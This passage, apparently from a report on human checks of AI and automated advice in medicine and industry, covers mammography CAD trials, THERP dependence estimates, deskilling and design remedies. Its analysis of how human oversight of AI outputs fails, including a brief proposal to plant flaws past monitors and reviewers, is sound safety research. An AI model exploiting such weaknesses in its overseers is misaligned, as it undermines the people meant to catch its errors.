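A safety case needs P(Hf|Mf), which here is the probability that a reader misses a cancer the tool has failed to mark. An engineer who knows only that readers miss 24.7 per cent of cancers without the tool might use that figure instead and claim that readers reduce the tool's misses by a factor of 4, when the true factor is 1.7. The unaided rate is an average over all cancers, whereas P(Hf|Mf) covers only those the tool misses, which tend to be harder. The unaided rate also leaves out the tool's effect on readers, who may be reassured by a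 blank image or distracted by unnecessary marks. Even readers who have learned to ignore the tool may perform differently than they would without it.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the second model with invented figures of a realistic size:

| Type of cancer | Share of cancers in the clinic | Tool misses it | Reader misses it when the tool marks it | Reader misses it when the tool does not |
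|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

For easy cancers, the reader's overall miss rate is 0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18, or 14.3 per cent. For difficult ones, it is 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90, or 60.5 per cent. Weighting these rates by how common each type is gives a miss rate of 18.9 per cent for all cancers.

Suppose the designers can make the tool ten times less likely to miss either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. The results per 1,000 cancers, if the reader's four miss rates stay the same, would be:

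| Version of the tool | Cancers the tool misses | Of these, cancers the reader also misses | All cancers the reader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 104 | 48 (46%) | 189 |
| Better on easy cancers | 47 | 38 (80%) | 187 |
| Better on difficult cancers | 67 | 15 (22%) | 171 |

Improving the tool on difficult cancers prevents 18 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients, while improving it on easy cancers prevents only two, even though the latter raises the tool's own accuracy more. Even with a perfect tool, readers would miss 166 cancers, because they sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has marked.

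The percentages in the third column matter for a safety case. When the tool gets better at easy cancers, the reader's miss rate on its remaining failures rises from 46 to 80 per cent, and the risk reduction factor falls from about 2.2 to 1.2. This happens even though the reader has not changed, because the tool no longer makes the mistakes that the reader was good at catching. In practice, the reader could also pay less attention or object less as the tool improves, for the reasons given in the previous section.

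Strigini and colleagues call the gap between the reader's two miss rates an importance index. It is 4 percentage points for the easy cancers and 50 for the difficult ones, which is why the second improvement helps much more. They warn that a large gap in real data does not prove that the tool influences the reader, because the tool may fail on harder cases. In the British trial, for example, the gap was 47 points when readers could see the marks and 43 when they could not, so nearly all of it came from the cases themselves.

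### Help for some readers, hindrance for others

The original analysis of the British trial found that the tool made no significant difference to how many cancers readers recalled, but the later studies show that readers did not ignore it.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious area, focusing on 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. When the tool correctly marked a cancerous area, readers were 2 percentage points more likely to call it suspicious than when they worked without the tool. When the tool left the area unmarked or gave it the wrong kind of mark, they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to do so. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

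The forms also showed that about 13.5 per cent of the correct recalls were correct by luck, because the reader had suspected a harmless area and missed the cancer. A test that counts only final decisions can therefore credit people with catching errors they never noticed.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, ranked the 50 readers by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without the tool. The 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the tool. The six best readers found 40 per cent of the 15 hardest cancers without the tool and 14.5 percentage points fewer with it.

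The finding about the best readers is tentative because it is based on six people and 15 cancers, the uncertainty range runs from 3 to 26 points, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Readers who score highest in one session also tend to score slightly lower in another by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because the ranking was only weakly related to how many cancers a reader found. If the effect is real, a hospital cannot assume that its best specialists are unaffected by a tool's errors.

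The trial contained few cancers that the tool had missed, so the group ran another experiment, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The new set had 30 cancers, and the tool had failed on 20 of them. Twenty readers saw the set with the tool's output and 19 others saw it without. Readers with the tool found 61 per cent of the cancers and readers without it found 73 per cent, not counting six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays.

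This experiment can separate the tool's influence on readers from the difficulty of cases that are hard for both. Readers without the tool missed 10 per cent of the cancers that it had marked correctly, but 46 per cent of those it had left completely unmarked. These readers saw no marks, so the increase comes from the cases themselves. Readers with the tool missed 67 per cent of the unmarked cancers, and the missing marks probably caused the additional 21 percentage points.

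The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing surprising results from the first. The readers with the tool had also learned in the earlier trial that it rarely missed a cancer. Nobody told them that this set of cases was different, and many did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

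### How independence is lost

Some cases are hard for both the person and the machine. Of the 60 cancers in the British trial, radiologists had caught 40 during routine screening and missed 20. The tool marked 36 of the 40 but only 9 of the 20, according to the counts that Povyakalo and colleagues give. Using a better reader helps only partly, since the cancers that were hard for most readers were also hard for the best six. A learned model may also have learned to overlook what doctors overlook, if doctors labelled its training cases.

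The person and the machine may also depend on the same sensor or display. In the 2004 experiment, the tool had failed on all six of the cancers that were probably invisible. Most of the experts who reviewed the six X-rays judged five of them to be of poor technical quality. Even a careful reader could not have seen what the film did not record. Similarly, if a plant's screen freezes and the model bases a recommendation on the old readings, those same readings will seem to the operator to support it. This kind of dependence is easier to find than the others because an engineer can trace where each reading comes from.

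Anchoring is the tendency to judge in line with the first answer one sees. The tool's makers meant the marks only to draw attention to areas that readers would then judge for themselves. But Alberdi and colleagues describe one reader who said she probably wouldn't have recalled a patient without the mark, but probably would now that she had seen it. Other readers treated the absence of a mark as evidence that the patient was healthy.

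Using the marks in this way was reasonable. The tool put about two marks on the average case, most of them false, so a mammogram with no marks was some evidence of health. A reader who takes this evidence into account may be right more often overall but catch fewer of the cancers the tool misses. The person can avoid anchoring by recording a judgement before seeing the machine's, but this doesn't help with cases that are hard for both.

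The machine's output may also determine what evidence the person sees. A doctor who reads only a model's summary of a scan cannot notice a collapsed lung that the summary leaves out. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested how often language models make such omissions. Each of 64 written radiology scenarios contained a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. Four models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

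The scenarios were artificial, the four models are weaker than today's best, and one flagship model that Shin tested kept reporting the dangerous findings. No doctors took part, so the experiment did not measure the miss rate of the human check. But a doctor who has only the summary, however skilled, will miss an omitted finding close to 100 per cent of the time, and having the original scan available helps only if the doctor looks at it.

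### The THERP formulas

Engineers who cannot measure dependence can estimate it with THERP, the nuclear industry method that supplied the earlier figures for human checkers. Its handbook, from Sandia National Labs, defines five levels of dependence between one human error and the next, each with a formula for the chance of the second error once the first has happened. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) reproduces the formulas. In the table, N is the basic error probability, the chance that the person fails when the first error has no effect on them.

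| Dependence | Chance of failure after the first error | If N = 0.01 | Factor | If N = 0.1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 17 | 0.145 | 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 7 | 0.23 | 4 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under these formulas, the first error leads to the second in one case out of 20 at low dependence, and in the other 19 the person fails at the usual rate. The first error leads to the second in one case out of seven at moderate dependence and one out of two at high dependence. Even a person who never made an error of their own would therefore have a factor of at most 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate and 2 at high. At high dependence, training that makes an operator ten times more reliable raises the factor only from 1.8 to 2. The company would gain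 more by giving the operator a separate gauge, if that reduced the dependence to low.

The invented plant has an accident every five years if its operator misses one in ten hazardous recommendations. If that one in ten is the operator's basic error probability, low dependence would mean an accident about every three and a half years, and high dependence slightly more than one a year.

The British mammography trial offers a rough indication of which dependence level fits a person who checks a machine. With a basic error probability of 0.247, the formulas give a probability of 35 per cent at moderate dependence and 62 per cent at high dependence that a reader will miss a cancer the tool has missed. Readers actually missed 57 per cent of these cancers without the tool and 59 per cent with it, close to the figure for high dependence. This is one trial of one old tool, and an operator with separate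 instruments could be much more independent of the machine.

### Rules for people, applied to a machine

Dependence is hard to estimate even when both errors are human. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) still call it a critical source of uncertainty and say that traditional methods rely on predefined levels or multipliers. If one analyst rates the dependence "moderate" and another rates it "high" for the same check, a claimed factor of 100 falls to 7 for the first analyst and 2 for the second.

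*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst first asks whether the two human failures involve the same system, place, people or procedures, and whether they happen close together in time. The analyst then works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for instance by leaving a person with less time or a wrong idea of what is happening.

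Most of these questions make sense for an operator who checks a model. The recommendation and the check involve the same equipment and the same screen and may be seconds apart, and a wrong recommendation can give the operator a wrong idea of the plant's state. But the method defines dependency only between two human failures. The question about shared people has no clear meaning when one party is a neural network, and there was no reason to include shared training data in a list made for human crews. An engineer can use the questions as a checklist but has little basis for using the probabilities.

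Herberger and Boring object that the THERP formulas can break the laws of probability. In their example, a first event occurs 70 per cent of the time and a second occurs 4 per cent of the time overall. The second can then occur in at most 5.7 per cent of the cases where the first does (0.04 divided by 0.7 is 0.057), but the formula for low dependence gives 8.8 per cent. This matters little for a model that rarely gives hazardous advice, because the formula exceeds the limit only when the first event is common.

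Their other objection is that THERP has no level for negative dependence, where a first error makes the second less likely. An operator who has just failed to start one pump may take more care with the next. A machine can also make mistakes that no person would make, and these may be easy to spot. The advanced trainee radiologists described earlier caught nearly nine out of ten wrong risk estimates, many of which plainly contradicted the written findings. For errors like these, the THERP formulas would overestimate the chance that the person misses them.

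An engineer who has measured how often people miss the model's own hazardous errors does not need the formulas. That miss rate already includes the dependence, so applying a formula would count the dependence twice. The formulas are useful when the only available figure comes from elsewhere, such as the operators' unaided error rate or a drill with invented errors. Invented errors can be especially misleading, because whoever invents them will tend to choose errors that a person can recognise.

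## Can people still override a machine that usually does the task for them?

When a company first tests its staff with an advisory model, most of them have been doing the job themselves until that week. Five years later, some have left and the rest have spent most of their time approving recommendations. The miss rate from that first test, which the safety case relies on, may no longer apply to the current staff.

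To reject a bad valve setting, an operator has to understand the process well enough to see that the setting is bad, know what the plant is doing at that moment, and feel able to object. People can lose this skill, awareness and confidence separately and at different speeds.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong.

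Designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they know how to, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over from it.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the process starts to swing, this operator will find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control.

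Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace this.

Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a current mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do that.

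All this matters most when the operator has to step in, because conditions are then unusual and the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. The automatic system may also have hidden the early signs of trouble by compensating for a growing fault until it no longer could.

Of Bainbridge's arguments, the one about monitoring applies most directly to advisory systems. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The computer may weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than any person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is also unclear why anyone should prefer it when the operator disagrees with the computer's decision.

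"Impossible" is too strong for many machine-learning systems. A model that outperforms a person on average can still make errors the person can easily see. The advanced trainee radiologists, for example, rejected most of the wrong risk estimates. An operator with a separate gauge also has information that the model lacks. Her argument is strongest where the person has only the information the machine has and is less able to interpret it.

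Keeping the machine advisory does not avoid the problem either. Bainbridge expected people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking problems through. She gave no figures for how fast these losses happen, and most of the measurements came later.

### Losing track of the situation

People often cope worse with a failure when a machine has been doing the task than when they have been doing it themselves. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In a typical experiment, people work with a reliable automatic aid until it stops working, and then have to carry on by hand.

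In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how good people's results were. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means that results improved at every step as the machine did more, and −1 means that they got worse at every step. The average correlation was 0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 after it broke down. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, one of the clearest cases, the correlation after the breakdown was −0.84.

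The contrast was sharper in six experiments that compared machines that only gather or analyse information with machines that also choose an action. The correlations were 0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after it failed. The same distinction separates systems that display advice from systems that ask for confirmation, so a radiologist who reaches a diagnosis using marks on the screen may stay better prepared for a failure than a nurse who approves a proposed dose.

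The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and one of her co-authors worked on both. The method uses only ranks and statistical significance, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate how much worse people became or to get a miss rate. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the ranking supports any conclusions about performance, and whether the trade-off appears in complex workplaces.

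A complete breakdown also differs from bad advice, because the person can see that the machine has stopped. The pooled results include a broader measure of awareness, which counts following wrong advice and missing events the machine failed to announce. This measure's average correlation with automation was −0.29. Awareness fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

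The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose, so their trouble after a breakdown probably came from losing track of the task, which can happen within a single session. Finding out what happens to skill over years requires studying people who supervise machines for a living.

### What pilots lose and what they keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised, but some of the thinking skills needed for manual flight had declined more. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots had become worse at keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

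Research from the 1970s found a similar split in pilots who had taken a break from flying. They kept their well-learned control skills, but within a few months they became significantly worse at carrying out procedures from memory and keeping track of their position.

Pilots lost their thinking skills sooner than their manual skills. This is a problem for human checks, because judging a recommendation seldom takes manual skill. A pharmacist who queries a dose or an operator who doubts a valve setting depends on thinking skills.

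Other studies suggest that even control skills can decline. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, they performed below the standard for an American airline transport licence on all five, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. A single test cannot show how well the pilots flew before they had automation, but it does show that a company should not rely on asking its staff whether they could still do the job.

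In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Practice was a better predictor of their precision than total flying experience or time since flight school. If the same holds for other jobs, operators' 20 years of experience is poor support for a claimed risk reduction factor when they have spent the last ten approving recommendations.

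### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence on machine learning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen, while the doctor still steers the camera and searches. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

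Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

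The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The uncertainty range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The miss rate can't be calculated from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If 40 per cent of patients had them in both periods, the endoscopists would have missed 29 per cent of affected patients before and 44 per cent afterwards. Their risk reduction factor as an unaided barrier would have fallen from 3.4 to 2.3.

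The AI may not have caused the drop. Examinations at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

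Some of the study's other figures support these doubts. With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than they had found before they had the AI. That difference could be chance, but randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so one would expect a rise. Either something else lowered detection in those months, or the doctors had begun to search less carefully even with the AI on. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started highest, as would happen if their earlier rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

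In the study's favour, detection fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The second group of patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, which would tend to raise detection. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials. As of October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

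Two later studies found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

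| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's rate was about the same after AI as before it. The experienced group's rate hardly changed at any point, but its uncertainty range includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also didn't help the six in this group find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

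Okumura and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and the analysis compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Over three years, doctors may also improve for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

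Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, so the AI's marks may have distracted them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for doctors to need the AI's help, and that the gap more likely came from differences between the patients. If Henry and East are right, the AI harms doctors' attention while it is on, and a test of their unaided skill would not detect that harm.

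Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results may both be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may disappear once people go back to working alone. That would reassure a hospital that plans to remove its AI, but a human check has to work while the machine is in daily use, so the Polish conditions are more relevant. A safety case also needs to include how often doctors find growths that the AI missed, which neither study measured.

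### People who never learn the job

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. A test for deskilling cannot detect this problem in newcomers who learn the job with the machine present, because they never had the manual skills to lose and the company has no earlier measurement to compare with.

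In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which draws on other people's research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. They warn that users may never develop the basic skills of the tasks they hand over, and that they need those skills to step in when the system fails. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, in the limbic, reports a similar warning from an editorial about AI in colonoscopy, that trainees could come to depend on the tool and it could hide their lack of skill until somebody takes it away.

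The Norwegian results fit this warning, but they also fit a more harmless explanation. The inexperienced doctors found many more polyps with AI, and most of the gain disappeared when they lost it. Junior doctors might be expected to improve over the roughly 17 months between the first phase and the last, but their adjusted results did not. The AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have reached a plateau, since another study found no further improvement after the first 300 examinations. The study cannot show which explanation is right because it had no comparison group that trained for the same period without AI. All seven doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so none was a true beginner.

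Doctors can also learn from AI. When a tool marks a flat, pale growth, a trainee sees what such growths look like and can examine it immediately. Okumura suggests that the better Japanese doctors may have applied skills learned in examinations with AI to those without it. His reply also cites a study in which trainees who had started with AI performed better in later colonoscopies.

Whether a newcomer learns probably depends on how much of the task they still do. In all these studies the doctor still steered the camera, searched the bowel and decided what to remove. A trainee pharmacist who only approves doses gets much less practice, and no comparable study has followed such trainees. Displaying advice instead of asking for approval may preserve more skill, but it can take longer. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people with a computer aid did worse because they made every decision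 themselves and then also had to check the computer.

### The confidence to object

An operator may see that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it. Bainbridge thought skilled operators object partly because they know they can take over if they have to. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Operators who are no longer confident that they can take over are less likely to do so.

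People may also hesitate to override a machine because they fear having to justify it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky.

If the operator at the invented plant wrongly rejects 1 per cent of recommendations, about 200 objections a year will be mistaken and fewer than two will be correct. A supervisor who always sided with the model in these disputes would be right about 99 per cent of the time. An operator who has been told 50 times that the model was right may reasonably stop raising doubts, including the one that would have prevented an accident.

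People's willingness to override a computer can also change from hour to hour. Bainbridge quotes a finding that people left most decisions to a computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. More overriding isn't necessarily safer, since busy people have less time to check whether the computer is right. People can also stay confident after their skills decline, like Gillen's pilots, who overrated their own flying. They may then readily override a good recommendation and replace it with a worse one.

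### How long a measured credit lasts

These studies give a rough idea of the timescales, but none provides a curve that an engineer could use to reduce a claimed factor year by year. An operator can lose track of the plant's state within one shift. Pilots' memory for procedures declined within a few months without practice. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell within about three months, though the AI may not have been the cause. The Japanese centre, however, found no decline in three years.

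Staff turnover can also lower the factor, even if nobody's skill fades. Suppose the invented plant has ten operators, who share the work equally and each miss one hazardous recommendation in ten. One leaves every year, and the replacement, who has only ever worked with the model, misses four in ten. After five years the average miss rate is 25 per cent, which lowers the factor from 10 to 4, and the plant can expect an accident every two years instead of every five. After ten years the factor is 2.5.

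The newcomers' miss rate is invented, and good training could make the real rate much lower. But managers are unlikely to notice the change from the plant's ordinary results, because several years could pass without an accident in either case.

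## Which designs make the human check stronger?

Reminding people to be careful achieves little. In the flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no measurable difference, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course on judging AI output. A company can instead change what the person sees first, what they must do before approving, how often they encounter an error, and what happens if they do nothing.

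### Judging before seeing the advice

Recording an answer before the machine's appears prevents anchoring and makes the person form their own view of the case.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

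Having radiologists judge first made little difference when the AI was wrong. Among findings on which experts rarely disagree, radiologists who saw the flags immediately were right in 62 per cent of these cases, and those who judged before seeing the flags were right in 66 per cent. These rates give risk reduction factors of 2.6 and 2.9, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

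The radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements after committing to them, so they also passed up much of the AI's good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found something similar in a small experiment, where people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after allowing for which answer was right.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared consulting the AI before and after making one's own judgement, in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who judged first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than the 75 per cent that doctors reached without AI. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute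 and a half excluding six doctors who did not follow the procedure. The trial measured average performance, so it cannot show which order is better when the AI is wrong.

In one study, doctors who made their diagnoses before consulting the AI then pasted them into it along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but in a sample of these cases its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not received a doctor's answer. Other companies could easily make the same design mistake. A model that repeats the doctor's error gives false reassurance, so the software should withhold the person's answer from the model until it has produced its own.

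### Looking at evidence the machine did not use

An operator with a separate source of evidence has a chance to notice when the model's data are wrong or incomplete. The University of York's *Optimising the machine and the human* (2020), a blog post by safety specialist Mark Sujan, gives the example of an automatic insulin pump. A nurse may see that a patient looks paler than usual, a sign the pump cannot detect.

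A nurse at the bedside gets this evidence without extra work. But Sujan warns that managers may fill the time the pump saves with other duties and leave the nurse to supervise it remotely. The nurse would then have little information beyond the pump's own data.

People also have to use the evidence, which the students in the 1999 experiment often failed to do. Software could keep the approval button disabled until the operator types in the reading from a separate gauge. Under the THERP formulas, if the gauge cut dependence from high to low, the operator's factor would rise from 1.8 to 7. The company would have to pay for the instrument and the time to read it.

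### Giving a reason for agreeing

If software asks for a reason only when someone rejects its advice, approving is quicker. Asking for a reason to approve as well removes that advantage and may make people look for a reason before they approve.

Trials of related prompts have been disappointing so far. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group just clicked "Proceed". The other three groups first had to identify an assumption behind the plan, consider what would happen if a critical step failed, or do both. None of the three overlooked significantly fewer errors than the group that just clicked.

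The group that looked for assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks it did worse than the group with no prompt. Because the adjustment reversed the result, it is poor evidence that the prompt either helped or hurt. These prompts also asked people to question the plan, which is slightly different from asking them to justify approving it.

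*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure, in which 373 people used AI recommendations to assess psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three interventions meant to keep people from automatically accepting the recommendations did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In a workplace, people can also learn to fill a compulsory box with a stock phrase. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking more pointed questions, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, but only when the stakes are high.

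### Explanations and warnings

Explanations are meant to help when a person cannot tell why the machine recommends something. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, while three others each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format.

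| Format of the advice | AI's main diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with a reason for each | 65% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The list of five more than doubled how often radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses. They may stop considering diagnoses that aren't on a list because the list looks complete. The comparison rests on few cases, because the AI was wrong on only four to seven of the 20, and not on the same ones in every format. The true miss rates are also higher than those in the table, since a radiologist can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one.

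Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists without AI. They accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them spot errors. Part of these radiologists' advantage came from better advice, and they also followed correct advice more often. Good explanations may therefore make people more accurate without making them better at catching the AI's errors.

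*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task. Showing the patient's weight in a dose calculation makes it easier to check, because a nurse can compare the weight with the chart. A radiologist given a paragraph on why a shadow is harmless still has to read the scan, so checking the advice takes as much effort as working without it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people made more wrong decisions about tutoring with wrong advice than with none, whether the advice came as a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text.

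Designers display a model's uncertainty to direct reviewers' attention to the cases that need it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust a model's housing estimates. But reviewers can't use a model's own score to spot the errors it makes with high confidence.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which other models supplied the warning. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were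 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' scores, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is the most encouraging trial of any remedy here, though the score averages over sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't give a miss rate. The traffic light can also mislead, because an error that all the models share will usually get a green light. Suppose an operator misses half of all hazardous recommendations without the light, but with it misses a fifth of those marked red and four-fifths of those marked green, because green is reassuring. The light then helps only if it marks more than half of the hazardous recommendations red.

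### Planting wrong recommendations

At airports, software inserts artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught the weapons. Planted errors, like these images, counteract the prevalence effect by making targets more common and feedback less reassuring. In the experiment with airport screeners, the benefit lasted after weapons became rare again.

Inserting deliberate errors helps the checker catch real ones but also leads to more needless objections. The ideal checker from the section on attention misses 56 per cent of wrong recommendations when one in 10,000 is wrong, and 16 per cent when one in 1,000 is. The hypothetical plant, with 20,000 recommendations a year, could raise the frequency from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 by inserting 18 errors a year. If the checker took these as seriously as real errors, real misses would fall from about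 one a year to one every three years, but needless objections would rise from about 300 a year to 3,200.

The software must also stop a planted error from taking effect if someone approves it. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, or people will learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed plant could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance. Staff who fear that may object to everything that looks like a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies also plant flaws and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers.

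### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first misses through fatigue or ignorance, but often trusts the first. A second crew member made no difference in the flight simulator, and THERP assumes that a second checker on a routine task misses half the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer cited decisions that did not exist, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

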